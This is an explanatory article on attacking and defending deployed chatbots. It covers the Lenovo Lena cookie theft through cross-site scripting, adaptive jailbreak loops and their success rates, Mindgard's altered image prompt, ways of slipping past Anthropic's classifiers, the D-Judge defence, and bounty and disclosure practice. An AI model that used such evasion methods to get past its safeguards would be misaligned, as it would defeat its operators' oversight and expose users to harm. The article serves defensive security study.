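A manipulated chatbot reveals less about a separate classifier, because the classifier's rules are normally not in the text the model receives. The chatbot can't recite rules it hasn't been given, though it might invent some. An attacker can still infer the rules from what the classifier blocks. If the classifier only looks for certain words, it is nearly useless once an attacker knows them, but knowing the rules helps less against a classifier that assesses the meaning of the whole answer.

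Tool descriptions usually have to be in the model's context because they tell the model what each tool is for and which details to supply when using it. SecureFlag describes an attacker who extracts these descriptions and finds no password, but learns the names of the tools and their parameters. This gives the attacker specific targets for the next attempt.

At the parcel firm, the lookup tool's description might mention an option, meant for staff, that adds the sender's telephone number to the record. Few customers would have thought to ask for the number. Customers who learn about the option still can't get the number if the software checks who is asking, but they may get it if the firm left the model to decide who can use the option.

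The same weakness can affect services as well as data. In another of SecureFlag's examples, a support system gives better service to customers with a certain membership code, and the prompt contains the code. An attacker who extracts it can pretend to be one of those customers. The attack would fail if the system took each customer's status from their account instead of from the conversation.

A tool's permissions limit how much data a manipulation can expose through it. If a chatbot's parcel lookup tool returns only parcels addressed to the logged-in customer, even a successful manipulation can reveal only those parcels and whatever else is in the model's context. If the tool accepts any parcel number, a manipulation could expose the entire parcel database.

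### Lenovo's support chatbot

The computer maker Lenovo had a support chatbot called Lena, which ran on GPT-4. In August 2025, Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) described how the news site's researchers obtained session cookies with a single 400-character message. A session cookie is a code that a website gives a browser after someone logs in. While the code is valid, anyone who presents it counts as logged in and needs no password.

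The researchers' message looked like a question about a laptop, but it also got Lena to include web-page code in the answer. Lenovo's server saved the answer in the chat history. When someone opened the chat, their browser ran the code as if it were part of Lenovo's own page and sent the session cookie to a server the researchers controlled. If the chat then passed to a human support agent, the agent's browser did the same. This kind of fault is called cross-site scripting, and it is much older than language models.

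Cybernews writes that an attacker with an agent's cookie could log in to the support platform under that agent's account and potentially read customers' chats, but it does not report that its researchers did so. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) lists further dangers, such as installing backdoors (hidden ways back in) and moving through Lenovo's corporate network. The researchers thought these might be possible but said they had not attempted them. The evidence is therefore good for cookie theft but much weaker for a takeover of Lenovo's network.

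Lenovo confirmed a cross-site scripting vulnerability in a statement to Cybernews and said it had promptly assessed the risk and taken corrective action. It thanked the researchers for reporting the flaw privately, which it said had allowed it to deploy a solution "without putting our customers at risk". But CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* notes that it is unclear whether criminals had used the flaw before the researchers reported it.

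Cybernews attributes Lena's part in the attack to the tendency of language models to please people. But programmers routinely ask language models to write web-page code, and Lena's answer became dangerous because Lenovo's website ran it. A website can instead display any code in an answer as plain text, which the browser doesn't execute. This precaution works whatever the model writes, much as a parameterised query protects a database whatever a visitor types.

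OWASP calls this kind of fault improper output handling. According to Help Net Security, it fell from fifth to tenth place in the 2026 list even though the category now covers more. It is still a serious risk, and operators still have good reason to take the precaution, particularly since it takes little effort and is well understood.

### Flaws shared by products on one model

The fault that exposed the cookies in the Lenovo case was in Lenovo's website, although CPO Magazine takes the case as a sign that chatbots can be vulnerable even when the technology comes from one of the industry's biggest names. The same message would not have exposed any cookies at another company that used GPT-4 but displayed its answers safely. Lenovo could have switched to a different model and still had the fault.

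Weaknesses in the model itself spread differently, because when a provider rents one model to thousands of businesses, all of their products use the same parameters and safety training. If a certain kind of role-play gets the bare model to write racial abuse, the parcel firm's chatbot and a bank's chatbot both start with that weakness. Each operator can reduce it in its own product. Suppose a manipulation works in 40% of attempts on the bare model, and the parcel firm's classifier catches three quarters of the resulting answers. If the two system prompts make no difference, the manipulation would succeed in 10% of attempts at the parcel firm and 40% at a bank with no filter. A repair by the provider could help both businesses.

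There is less evidence than the simple mechanism might suggest that products inherit flaws from the models they are built on. The Decoder reports that the data scientist Riley Goodside manipulated GPT-3 with a prompt injection in September 2022. The blogger Shawn Wang then used the method to expose the prompts of Notion AI, a writing assistant, and Liu used it on Bing Chat. But Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, so it can't have inherited a flaw peculiar to GPT-3. The three cases are better evidence of a weakness common to the language models of the time, as one would expect if the cause is that models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

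The McGill audit offers a closer comparison because both of its Claude systems ran the same model. Both resisted nearly every attack, so the model's resistance seems to have carried over from one system to the other. But with so few successful attacks, the audit provides little evidence about whether a particular flaw would carry over too.

Sierra attributed the attack on Gap's chatbot to misconfigured safeguards at that one client, which suggests that the setup around a model matters. A flaw in the surrounding software can also affect organisations that use different models. Open WebUI, for example, showed administrators' prompts to ordinary users regardless of which model an organisation had connected.

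To measure how far a model's flaws carry over to products built on it, researchers could run the same attacks on the bare model, on several of those products and on similar products built on other models. If the attacks succeeded much more often on the products that shared the model, those products would probably have inherited the flaws from it. The researchers would need the operators' help, because a customer often can't tell which model a chatbot uses, and an operator may change it without notice.

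## How attackers use each result to improve the next attempt

Most attempts to manipulate a deployed system fail, but each takes little effort, and the attacker usually learns something from the failure. The attacker can change the input and try again, and other people can start from whatever worked.

### The loop and its feedback

A customer who wants a rude verse from the parcel firm's chatbot asks for one, judges how close the reply came, changes his request and asks again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of loop as the common structure of most adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence they meet. A person can run the loop by hand, or a program can run it thousands of times.

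How well the loop works depends on what the attacker can see. Some attackers can inspect the model's internal numbers. Others see only a score, such as a filter's confidence that a message is harmful. If rewording the message lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.91, the change helped, even though the filter still blocked the message. An ordinary user sees only the reply, and would have got the same refusal both times.

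But the customer still learns something from a refusal. If the chatbot replies that it can't reveal the compensation limit, he knows that there is one. The same stock apology every time suggests that a separate filter blocked the answer, whereas a refusal that mentions the details of his request probably came from the model.

Suppose the filter blocks a verse that both swears and mocks the firm. The customer thinks it equally likely that the filter objects to swearing or to mockery, so he asks for a verse that only mocks. Say this verse has a 90% chance of getting through if swearing was the problem, and a 10% chance if mockery was. If the filter blocks it too, the probability that mockery is the problem rises from 50% to

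(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

If the model had not refused the verse, the probability that swearing was the problem would have risen to 90%. The attacker therefore learns as much from the refusal as he would have from a success.

Real replies are less reliable evidence because they vary by chance. An attacker may abandon a change that would have worked on the next attempt, and some defences return misleading replies to make this more likely.

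### Shared successes

An attacker who publishes a successful input saves other people most of the work. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, a person working alone needs 50 attempts on average, and a thousand people working separately need about 50,000. If one of them posts an input that works half the time, the others need about two attempts each, and the total falls to about 2,050. The provider can also read the post, so sharing an input may shorten the time it works.

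*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an early competition with ten challenges, in which contestants had to make a language model print a harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key instead of doing its task. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for three models of the time, competing for prizes worth $37,500.

Only 7% to 8% of the prompts that contestants tried on the competition's practice page succeeded, compared with about 83% of the entries they submitted for a score. Presumably they submitted mostly prompts that had already worked in practice. The organisers had believed the challenges were robust, but thousands of people were trying, and they solved nine of the ten within a few days despite the low success rate in practice.

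Contestants also refined their existing prompts. The practice prompts grew longer for a while, with sudden jumps that the organisers attribute to the discovery of a new technique. They became shorter near the deadline because the scoring rewarded brevity.

Nobody solved the tenth challenge, which accepted only emojis as input. The organisers and many contestants thought a solution existed, but contestants had trouble making gradual progress, and many probably gave up. Attackers have difficulty improving their attempts when they can't tell a near miss from a complete failure.

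### The chance of success in many attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. At p = 0.2%, it is about 10% after 50. A success rate that looks negligible in a single test can therefore be a serious risk for a system that attackers can try as often as they like.

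Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each reply has a better chance at the next attempt. A ban ends the series unless the attacker opens another account. A patch lowers the chance partway through, though an update can also raise it by accident, as happened with bullying requests when Google released a new Gemini model during the McGill audit. Some requests may be practically impossible however often the attacker repeats them. Invented numbers show how much these differences matter:

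| What happens during the 50 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes and each attempt has a 2% chance | 64% |
| The attacker learns, adding 0.2 percentage points to the chance each time | 97% |
| The provider bans the attacker for good after 10 attempts | 18% |
| The provider patches the system after 20 attempts, cutting the chance to 0.2% | 37% |
| Half of all targets have a 4% chance and the other half are impossible | 44% |

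In the last row, the average chance at the first attempt is still 2%. But if the attacker chose an impossible target, further attempts are useless, so the figure cannot rise above 50%. Whenever targets differ in difficulty and their individual chances stay fixed, putting the average chance into the formula gives too high a result.

The formula can be compared with published tests of prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for two later models.

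| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Success within several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula's predictions were too high every time, and the gap was widest after 100 or more attempts. The most likely reason is that each test mixes easy and hard targets. Attackers succeed quickly on the easy ones, and the remaining ones are much harder than the average suggests. Results also depend on the environment. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

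Published rates can also use different denominators. Anthropic reports that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a web browser with improved safeguards, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The share of environments with at least one success could be many times that. It would be 76% if the attempts were independent, but the true figure is probably lower for the reason given above.

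### Mindgard and the altered prompt

In June 2026 the BBC reported that researchers had repeatedly got round a provider's fixes. Mindgard, a British AI security firm, had slightly altered a widely shared prompt for getting funny pictures from ChatGPT. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which summarises the BBC's report, the altered prompt didn't specify a subject but made the GPT-5.4 model produce gory and sexualised images.

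Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who discovered the problem, said the images disturbed him. Peter Garraghan, the firm's founder and a professor at Lancaster University, was particularly troubled that such innocent-looking text had produced them. A filter that checks requests for forbidden subjects would find nothing in such a prompt, so a filter would have to check the finished image instead.

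Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and said it received an automated reply. An attempted fix blocked the prompt, but the researchers easily got round it. OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it. The company then said it had added safeguards against "this type of prompt" and that it used automated systems and human review to block harmful material. The researchers found that prompts with further small changes still got through.

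Mindgard had a similar experience with an earlier weakness. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) concerns sexualised images of real and fictitious people. The firm found the problem on 1 January, reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published it on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed what appears to be the same weakness, but the researchers told the BBC that another method still worked.

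OpenAI has not published how its repairs worked. Since small changes were enough to defeat them, they may have blocked particular wordings more reliably than forbidden images. An attacker who meets such a repair learns that the old wording no longer works but still has good reason to try a new one. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports the view of Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, that developers and researchers are in a constant game of cat and mouse.

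In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had also used the prompt to get similar images from Grok, though they looked more stylised than ChatGPT's. Mindgard showed Axios a video of the prompt working that weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

Both accounts could be accurate. If the prompt worked in 5% of attempts, for example, someone who tried it ten times would have a 60% chance of failing every time. Mindgard's explanation would be easier to assess if the coverage gave a success rate for either product. As a security firm, Mindgard also benefits when the public worries about such weaknesses. The case is good evidence that the repairs to ChatGPT were incomplete, but it doesn't show how often a determined user would get a forbidden image.

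### Results from persistent attackers

Nasr and colleagues got past 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an attack that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence will resist new ones.

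The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail at all, not how much computing power it would take to defeat them. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants succeeded at every task in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded at 69%. A task counted as soon as anyone succeeded, so the result doesn't show what one person could do.

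In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used four reasoning models to attack nine models. The attackers got maximally harmful answers to 2.86% of 70 requests from Claude 4 Sonnet, 61.43% from GPT-4o and 90% from DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers put the requests to DeepSeek-V3 directly, only about 4% got such an answer, so the attackers' persistence accounts for most of the harmful answers from that model. The paper's overall success rate of 97.14% counts a request as successful if any attacker got the answer from any of the nine models, so it greatly overstates the danger from a typical model.

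In a 2026 test reported in *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues let an attacker see the score of a new jailbreak detector. After nine rounds, the attacker had reached 11.11% of its goals. An attack of the same type that ignored the detector succeeded 0.56% of the time against one of the models they studied. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the higher one counts a goal as reached if any of several candidate prompts worked. Still, the success rate rose with the number of rounds, which suggests that seeing the score helped the attacker. The test used small open models that draft all the words of an answer together, so the percentages may not apply to large commercial chatbots.

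More recent commercial models feature in Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. He tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five automatic judges agreed:

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to the replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
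| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Adapting to the model's replies helped attackers a lot against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but hardly at all against Fable 5.1. Most successes came within one or two refinements, and further rounds added little. An attacker who has failed several times may therefore do better to try a different request than to continue with the same one.

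Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least resistant overall. Franco attacked it with a different model because he no longer considered the earlier attacker the strongest available, so the change of attacker may explain part of the difference. The adaptive search had a low success rate against Fable 5 because that model gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

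### Whether attackers always win

According to the formula, any system with an attack success rate above zero will eventually fail if attempts are independent and the attacker never stops. Nasr and colleagues add that no test can prove a defence robust, even when the test fails to break it. Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

Franco's conclusion is right for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer. His attacks got at least 620 harmful answers from each model, at little cost and without a human expert. But an attacker who wants one particular answer from one particular model is much less likely to succeed, since the adaptive search failed on more than nine out of ten requests.

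The same attackers also do much better against some systems than others, which is hard to reconcile with the view that persistent attackers always win. In Anthropic's tests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Schneier on Security reports. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but Hagendorff and colleagues found an even wider gap between models, and success rates in the McGill audit ranged from 2% to 67%. Some providers' defenses evidently work, at least against these attackers.

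A low rate can also mean that the attackers were weak. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, 90% of the requests got a maximally harmful answer from at least one model when DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker, compared with only 12.86% when Qwen3 235B was. Qwen did worse partly because it kept disclosing its strategy. A provider that tested its model only against Qwen would have been far too confident. Comparing systems that faced the same attackers is more informative than any single rate, though a better attacker might narrow the gaps.

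Claude 4 Sonnet refused in about half of its replies to the attackers, compared with 4% for DeepSeek-V3. If it refused ordinary customers' questions as often, that would be a serious drawback of its resistance to attack.

Even so, a system can be much safer without being unbreakable. If attempts are independent, cutting the success rate from 2% to 0.2% raises the average number of attempts needed from 50 to 500. The attacker spends more time and money, and the operator has ten times as many chances to notice. Many attackers would presumably give up or go elsewhere. Sierra's attacker, for example, tried the chatbots of more than a dozen companies and got through at only one. A more resistant chatbot would help the parcel firm in the same way, although some of the people it turned away might move on to a competitor's.

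## Limiting and repairing the damage

Even a system that resists most manipulation will sometimes fail, so providers and operators put several safeguards around a model, each of which reduces only some harms. They also need a plan for when all the safeguards fail.

### The layers a message passes through

An input classifier can check a customer's message to the parcel firm's chatbot before the model answers. It works best on requests that are recognizable from their wording, such as an open request for a poison recipe or a jailbreak widely copied from the internet. It does little against innocent-looking text like the altered prompt that Mindgard used to get gory images. It also misses an advertisement in a parcel note if the firm checks only what customers type.

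The next layer is the model's training. Unlike a filter, a trained model can give a partial answer, such as explaining how dangerous a poison is without giving the recipe. Training reduces every kind of content the provider forbids, and it can teach a model to ignore most planted instructions. It leaves gaps where there were few safety examples, and it doesn't include the parcel firm's own rules about topics and tone. A provider could add activation capping at this stage, and an operator could add a reminder to the prompt, though reminders made some chatbots refuse legitimate questions.

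An output classifier checks the answer, so the wording of the request matters less. It can stop racial abuse, a sexual image or poison instructions however the user got the model to produce them. But an invented refund policy or a planted recommendation looks like any other answer, and the classifier can't detect it without facts to check it against.

The most dependable way to protect records and money is to limit the tools and data the model can use, because ordinary software enforces those limits. For example, a lookup tool might return only the logged-in customer's parcels. These limits don't prevent insults or bad medical advice, because the model can produce both without using a tool.

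Providers monitor accounts mostly after the conversation. A provider that notices dozens of refused requests from one account can suspend the account to stop further attempts, but it can't take back an answer the user has already read. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring among the safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5, but gives no measurements of how much either helps.

The layers can also fail together. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that four leading chatbots supplied information for hypothetical attacks despite initial refusals.

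### What Anthropic's classifiers stop and cost

The most detailed public measurements are of Anthropic's classifiers, which screen for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for what to allow and block, and a model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. The rules might allow college chemistry homework but forbid help with making a chemical weapon.

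According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also needed 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), so the increase amounts to only about 19 conversations.

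*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past a system of this type, in which one classifier checked only the question and another only the answer. An attacker could spread a request across harmless-looking pieces of text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing.

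The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair. To cut computing costs, the researchers added a lighter filter that passed only suspicious exchanges on to the classifier. In the final version, this filter is a probe, a weighted sum of activations that the model already computes. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about one twenty-thousandth as much computing as a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm.

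Testers tried to make each version answer eight forbidden questions. A flaw counted as high-risk if a single method got answers to more than five of them, and each of those answers scored at least half as high for harmful detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
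| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is certain, and Anthropic estimates the remaining computing overhead at roughly 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Testers found no method that worked on all eight questions against the final version. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find such methods against the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort.

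Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older type of system refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.05% also includes every query the system flagged, and some of those may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate could be even lower.

Classifiers can reduce harm even when attackers get past them, because the disguises attackers use to do so make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with known answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with another. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

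### Why a small error rate blocks many people

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its classifier detects 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate conversations. These invented rates give the following result, counting one user per conversation:

| | Attacks | Legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 |
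| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

About 91% of the people the classifier blocks have done nothing wrong. It wrongly blocks only 1% of legitimate users, but they outnumber attackers 999 to 1, so it blocks about ten times as many legitimate users as there are attackers. Among a million users, catching every attacker would stop 50 more attacks but still leave 9,990 people with an unjustified refusal.

Using two filters in sequence can help a great deal. Say the first sends the second 98% of the attacks and 5% of the legitimate conversations, about 51,000 conversations in all. If the second then blocks 97% of those attacks and 1% of those legitimate conversations, the two together stop 951 attacks and block only about 500 legitimate conversations. A 1% error rate on legitimate conversations is harder for the second filter to achieve than it would be on general traffic, because it receives only conversations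 that already look suspicious.

An average rate also doesn't show which users are refused most often. If half of the 9,990 false alarms fell on 20,000 conversations about chemistry, a chemistry teacher would have about a 25% chance of being refused in each conversation, while most other users would hardly notice the filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic doesn't show how often biologists are refused.

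Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a larger "safety margin" than earlier models had. This margin blocks requests that are probably harmless unless they look very clearly safe. The classifiers also block authorised break-in tests, a normal part of security work, until the company has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

The margin can shrink later, as it did when Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so a biologist who is wrongly blocked gets a weaker answer instead of none.

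Whether 9,990 refusals are too many depends on what the 950 attackers wanted. The parcel firm would be foolish to turn away that many customers to prevent 950 rude poems. A provider might accept the same number of refusals if even one of those attackers could have used the answer to make a biological weapon.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

An attacker who refines each attempt still gets feedback from classifiers and refusals. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to make that feedback less useful in automated attacks in which one model writes the messages and another, the judge, scores how harmful each reply is.

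D-Judge rewrites every reply before it leaves the system. The rewritten reply is supposed to mean the same but look more harmful to the judge that scores replies for the attacker. A harmless reply then gets a high score, so the attacker builds on an approach that isn't working, or stops because the score indicates success. A second component, the semantic gate, checks that the original and rewritten replies imply each other. If they don't, D-Judge tries again, up to five times.

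To train the rewriter, the researchers collected 17,988 moderately harmful answers and had a model reword each one several times. They kept the rewordings that had the same meaning and used Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta, to rate how harmful each one was. They then trained a small model to favor the wording rated more harmful.

Gong and colleagues tested five attacks on GPT-4o that spread over several turns, using 159 harmful goals. On average, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time without a defence, 40.4% with the best of the ten existing defences they compared, and 8.6% with D-Judge. The researchers judged success on the model's original answer, before rewriting, so that D-Judge did not get credit merely for confusing the scorer.

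D-Judge protects less well in other conditions. The attack that resisted it best succeeded 17.0% of the time, but 30.8% of the time when the attacker carried on after the judge had reported complete success. In another test of that attack, with a different scoring scale, D-Judge cut the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with the newer GPT-5.4. The researchers also concede that D-Judge is unlikely to stop an attacker who perfects a prompt on another model first. A person who reads the replies might not be fooled, since a harmless answer in forceful language still contains nothing useful.

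D-Judge also rewrites replies to honest users, and GPT-4's average score on MT-Bench, a general conversation test scored out of 10, fell from 8.99 to 8.34. Its writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25, while its coding score rose slightly. The true loss may be smaller, because another model awards these scores and D-Judge is designed to distort such scores. Results barely changed on an instruction-following test that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

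Rewriting also delays replies. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and averages 1.5 attempts in ordinary conversations, so a 300-token reply would arrive about 2.4 seconds later.

A more serious problem is that the rewriter is instructed to remove warnings, disclaimers and words such as "might", and to use commands. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot about combining two medicines, and the model answers that the combination might be safe for most adults but the customer should check with a pharmacist. A rewrite that drops the "might" or the advice could hurt someone. The semantic gate should reject such a rewrite, but neither benchmark measures whether rewrites keep warnings.

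Gong and colleagues also trained a version that makes replies look less harmful, partly by adding cautious wording. The attack that was hardest to stop succeeded 34.8% of the time against this version, about twice as often as against the main one. This version would probably still suit a pharmacy better, because leaving out a necessary caution is more dangerous to a patient than adding an unnecessary one.

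### Repairing a live system

Suppose the parcel firm discovers that notes from one sender have been making its chatbot advertise a rival courier. It has to stop the harm before it understands the cause. Withholding the notes from the model would stop the advertisements and, unlike switching off the whole chatbot, let customers keep tracking parcels. Before changing anything, the firm should save the conversations and the exact instructions in use, or it may be unable to reproduce the fault.

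Operators can narrow a system during an incident only if the controls for doing so already exist. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an example, though not one of ordinary repair. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the export controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* adds that the models returned with further limits meant to address the government's concerns.

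To find the cause, the parcel firm can replay the saved conversations with and without the note, much as xAI did with lines of Grok's instructions. If the advertisements disappear without the note, the note was the cause. If they continue, the instruction may have come from somewhere else, such as an entry in the chatbot's memory.

The repair should address the cause, because blocking the rival's name would stop this advertisement but not others. The firm could instead show notes to customers directly, without passing them through the model. It should also change any password the incident exposed.

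The firm should next test variants of the attack. Repeating the original is a poor test, since OpenAI's first fix for Mindgard's prompt failed against small changes. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one success in 95% of such tests (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, if attempts are independent). The result doesn't apply to kinds of attack the firm didn't think of. The firm should also repeat a set of ordinary customer questions, since a repair can cause new refusals or reopen an old weakness.

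Finally, the firm should tell the people affected. Recipients who saw the advertisement need to know that it wasn't the firm's advice. If the chatbot had revealed addresses, the people living there would need to know, even though they had never used the chat. If the fault lies in the model, the firm should also tell the provider, so that it can protect other operators.

### Paying for flaw reports

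Outsiders often find a flaw before the company does, and a bug bounty offers to pay them for reporting it privately. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems. It pays for indirect prompt injections that make a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes general jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or facts that a search engine would find.

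Those exclusions save staff from reviewing thousands of trivial screenshots. The 50% requirement is harder to defend, because an injection that works 10% of the time would still hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 people's agents visited the page.

OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks in private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. A jailbreak counts as universal if it defeats the entire test set for applicants, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also has a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks, and hopes it will bring in reports of jailbreaks already circulating publicly.

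Bounty programmes need a way to rank reports. 0DIN, for example, rates extracting a system prompt as low in severity and disclosing a model's parameters as severe. A fixed rating for each type of flaw is simple, but it does not account for what a leaked prompt contains.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks depends more on circumstances. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the report counts as informational. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

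### Legal protection and coordinated disclosure

A researcher who tests a chatbot without permission may break its terms of service. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, argues that safety researchers in effect face the threat of bans or legal action under leading companies' terms. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research.

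HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard version in January. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue, to waive some restrictive terms and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. The promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. If the parcel firm adopted it, a tester would have the firm's permission to probe the chatbot, but the model's provider might still object.

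*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises proposals from a paper with 34 authors. They include a safe harbor, bounties that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and a standard flaw report. The report should identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the flaw violates. For flaws in a model's output, it should also include how often the bad output appears.

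Many flaws affect more than one company's models. Mindgard's altered prompt worked on ChatGPT and then on Grok, and a report sent only to OpenAI would not have warned xAI. Longpre and Appel therefore propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every affected developer, host and app maker. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the center could extend while companies worked on a repair. Their post does not settle who would run the center or pay for it. A collection of unrepaired flaws would also be a tempting target for attackers.

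### When to publish a flaw

Publicizing a flaw warns users and other operators and puts pressure on a company that is slow to respond. OpenAI took further action on Mindgard's report only after the BBC contacted it. But a news article that includes a working prompt saves attackers from having to find one.

Suppose five people a day exploit a secret flaw and the provider takes 60 days to repair it, for a total of 300 uses. If publishing the full details cut the repair time to three days but raised use to 500 people a day, the total would be 1,500. If a warning without the working details led to a repair in ten days and raised use to ten people a day, the total would be 100. These numbers are invented, and with others full publication could be best, for instance if attackers already shared the method widely.

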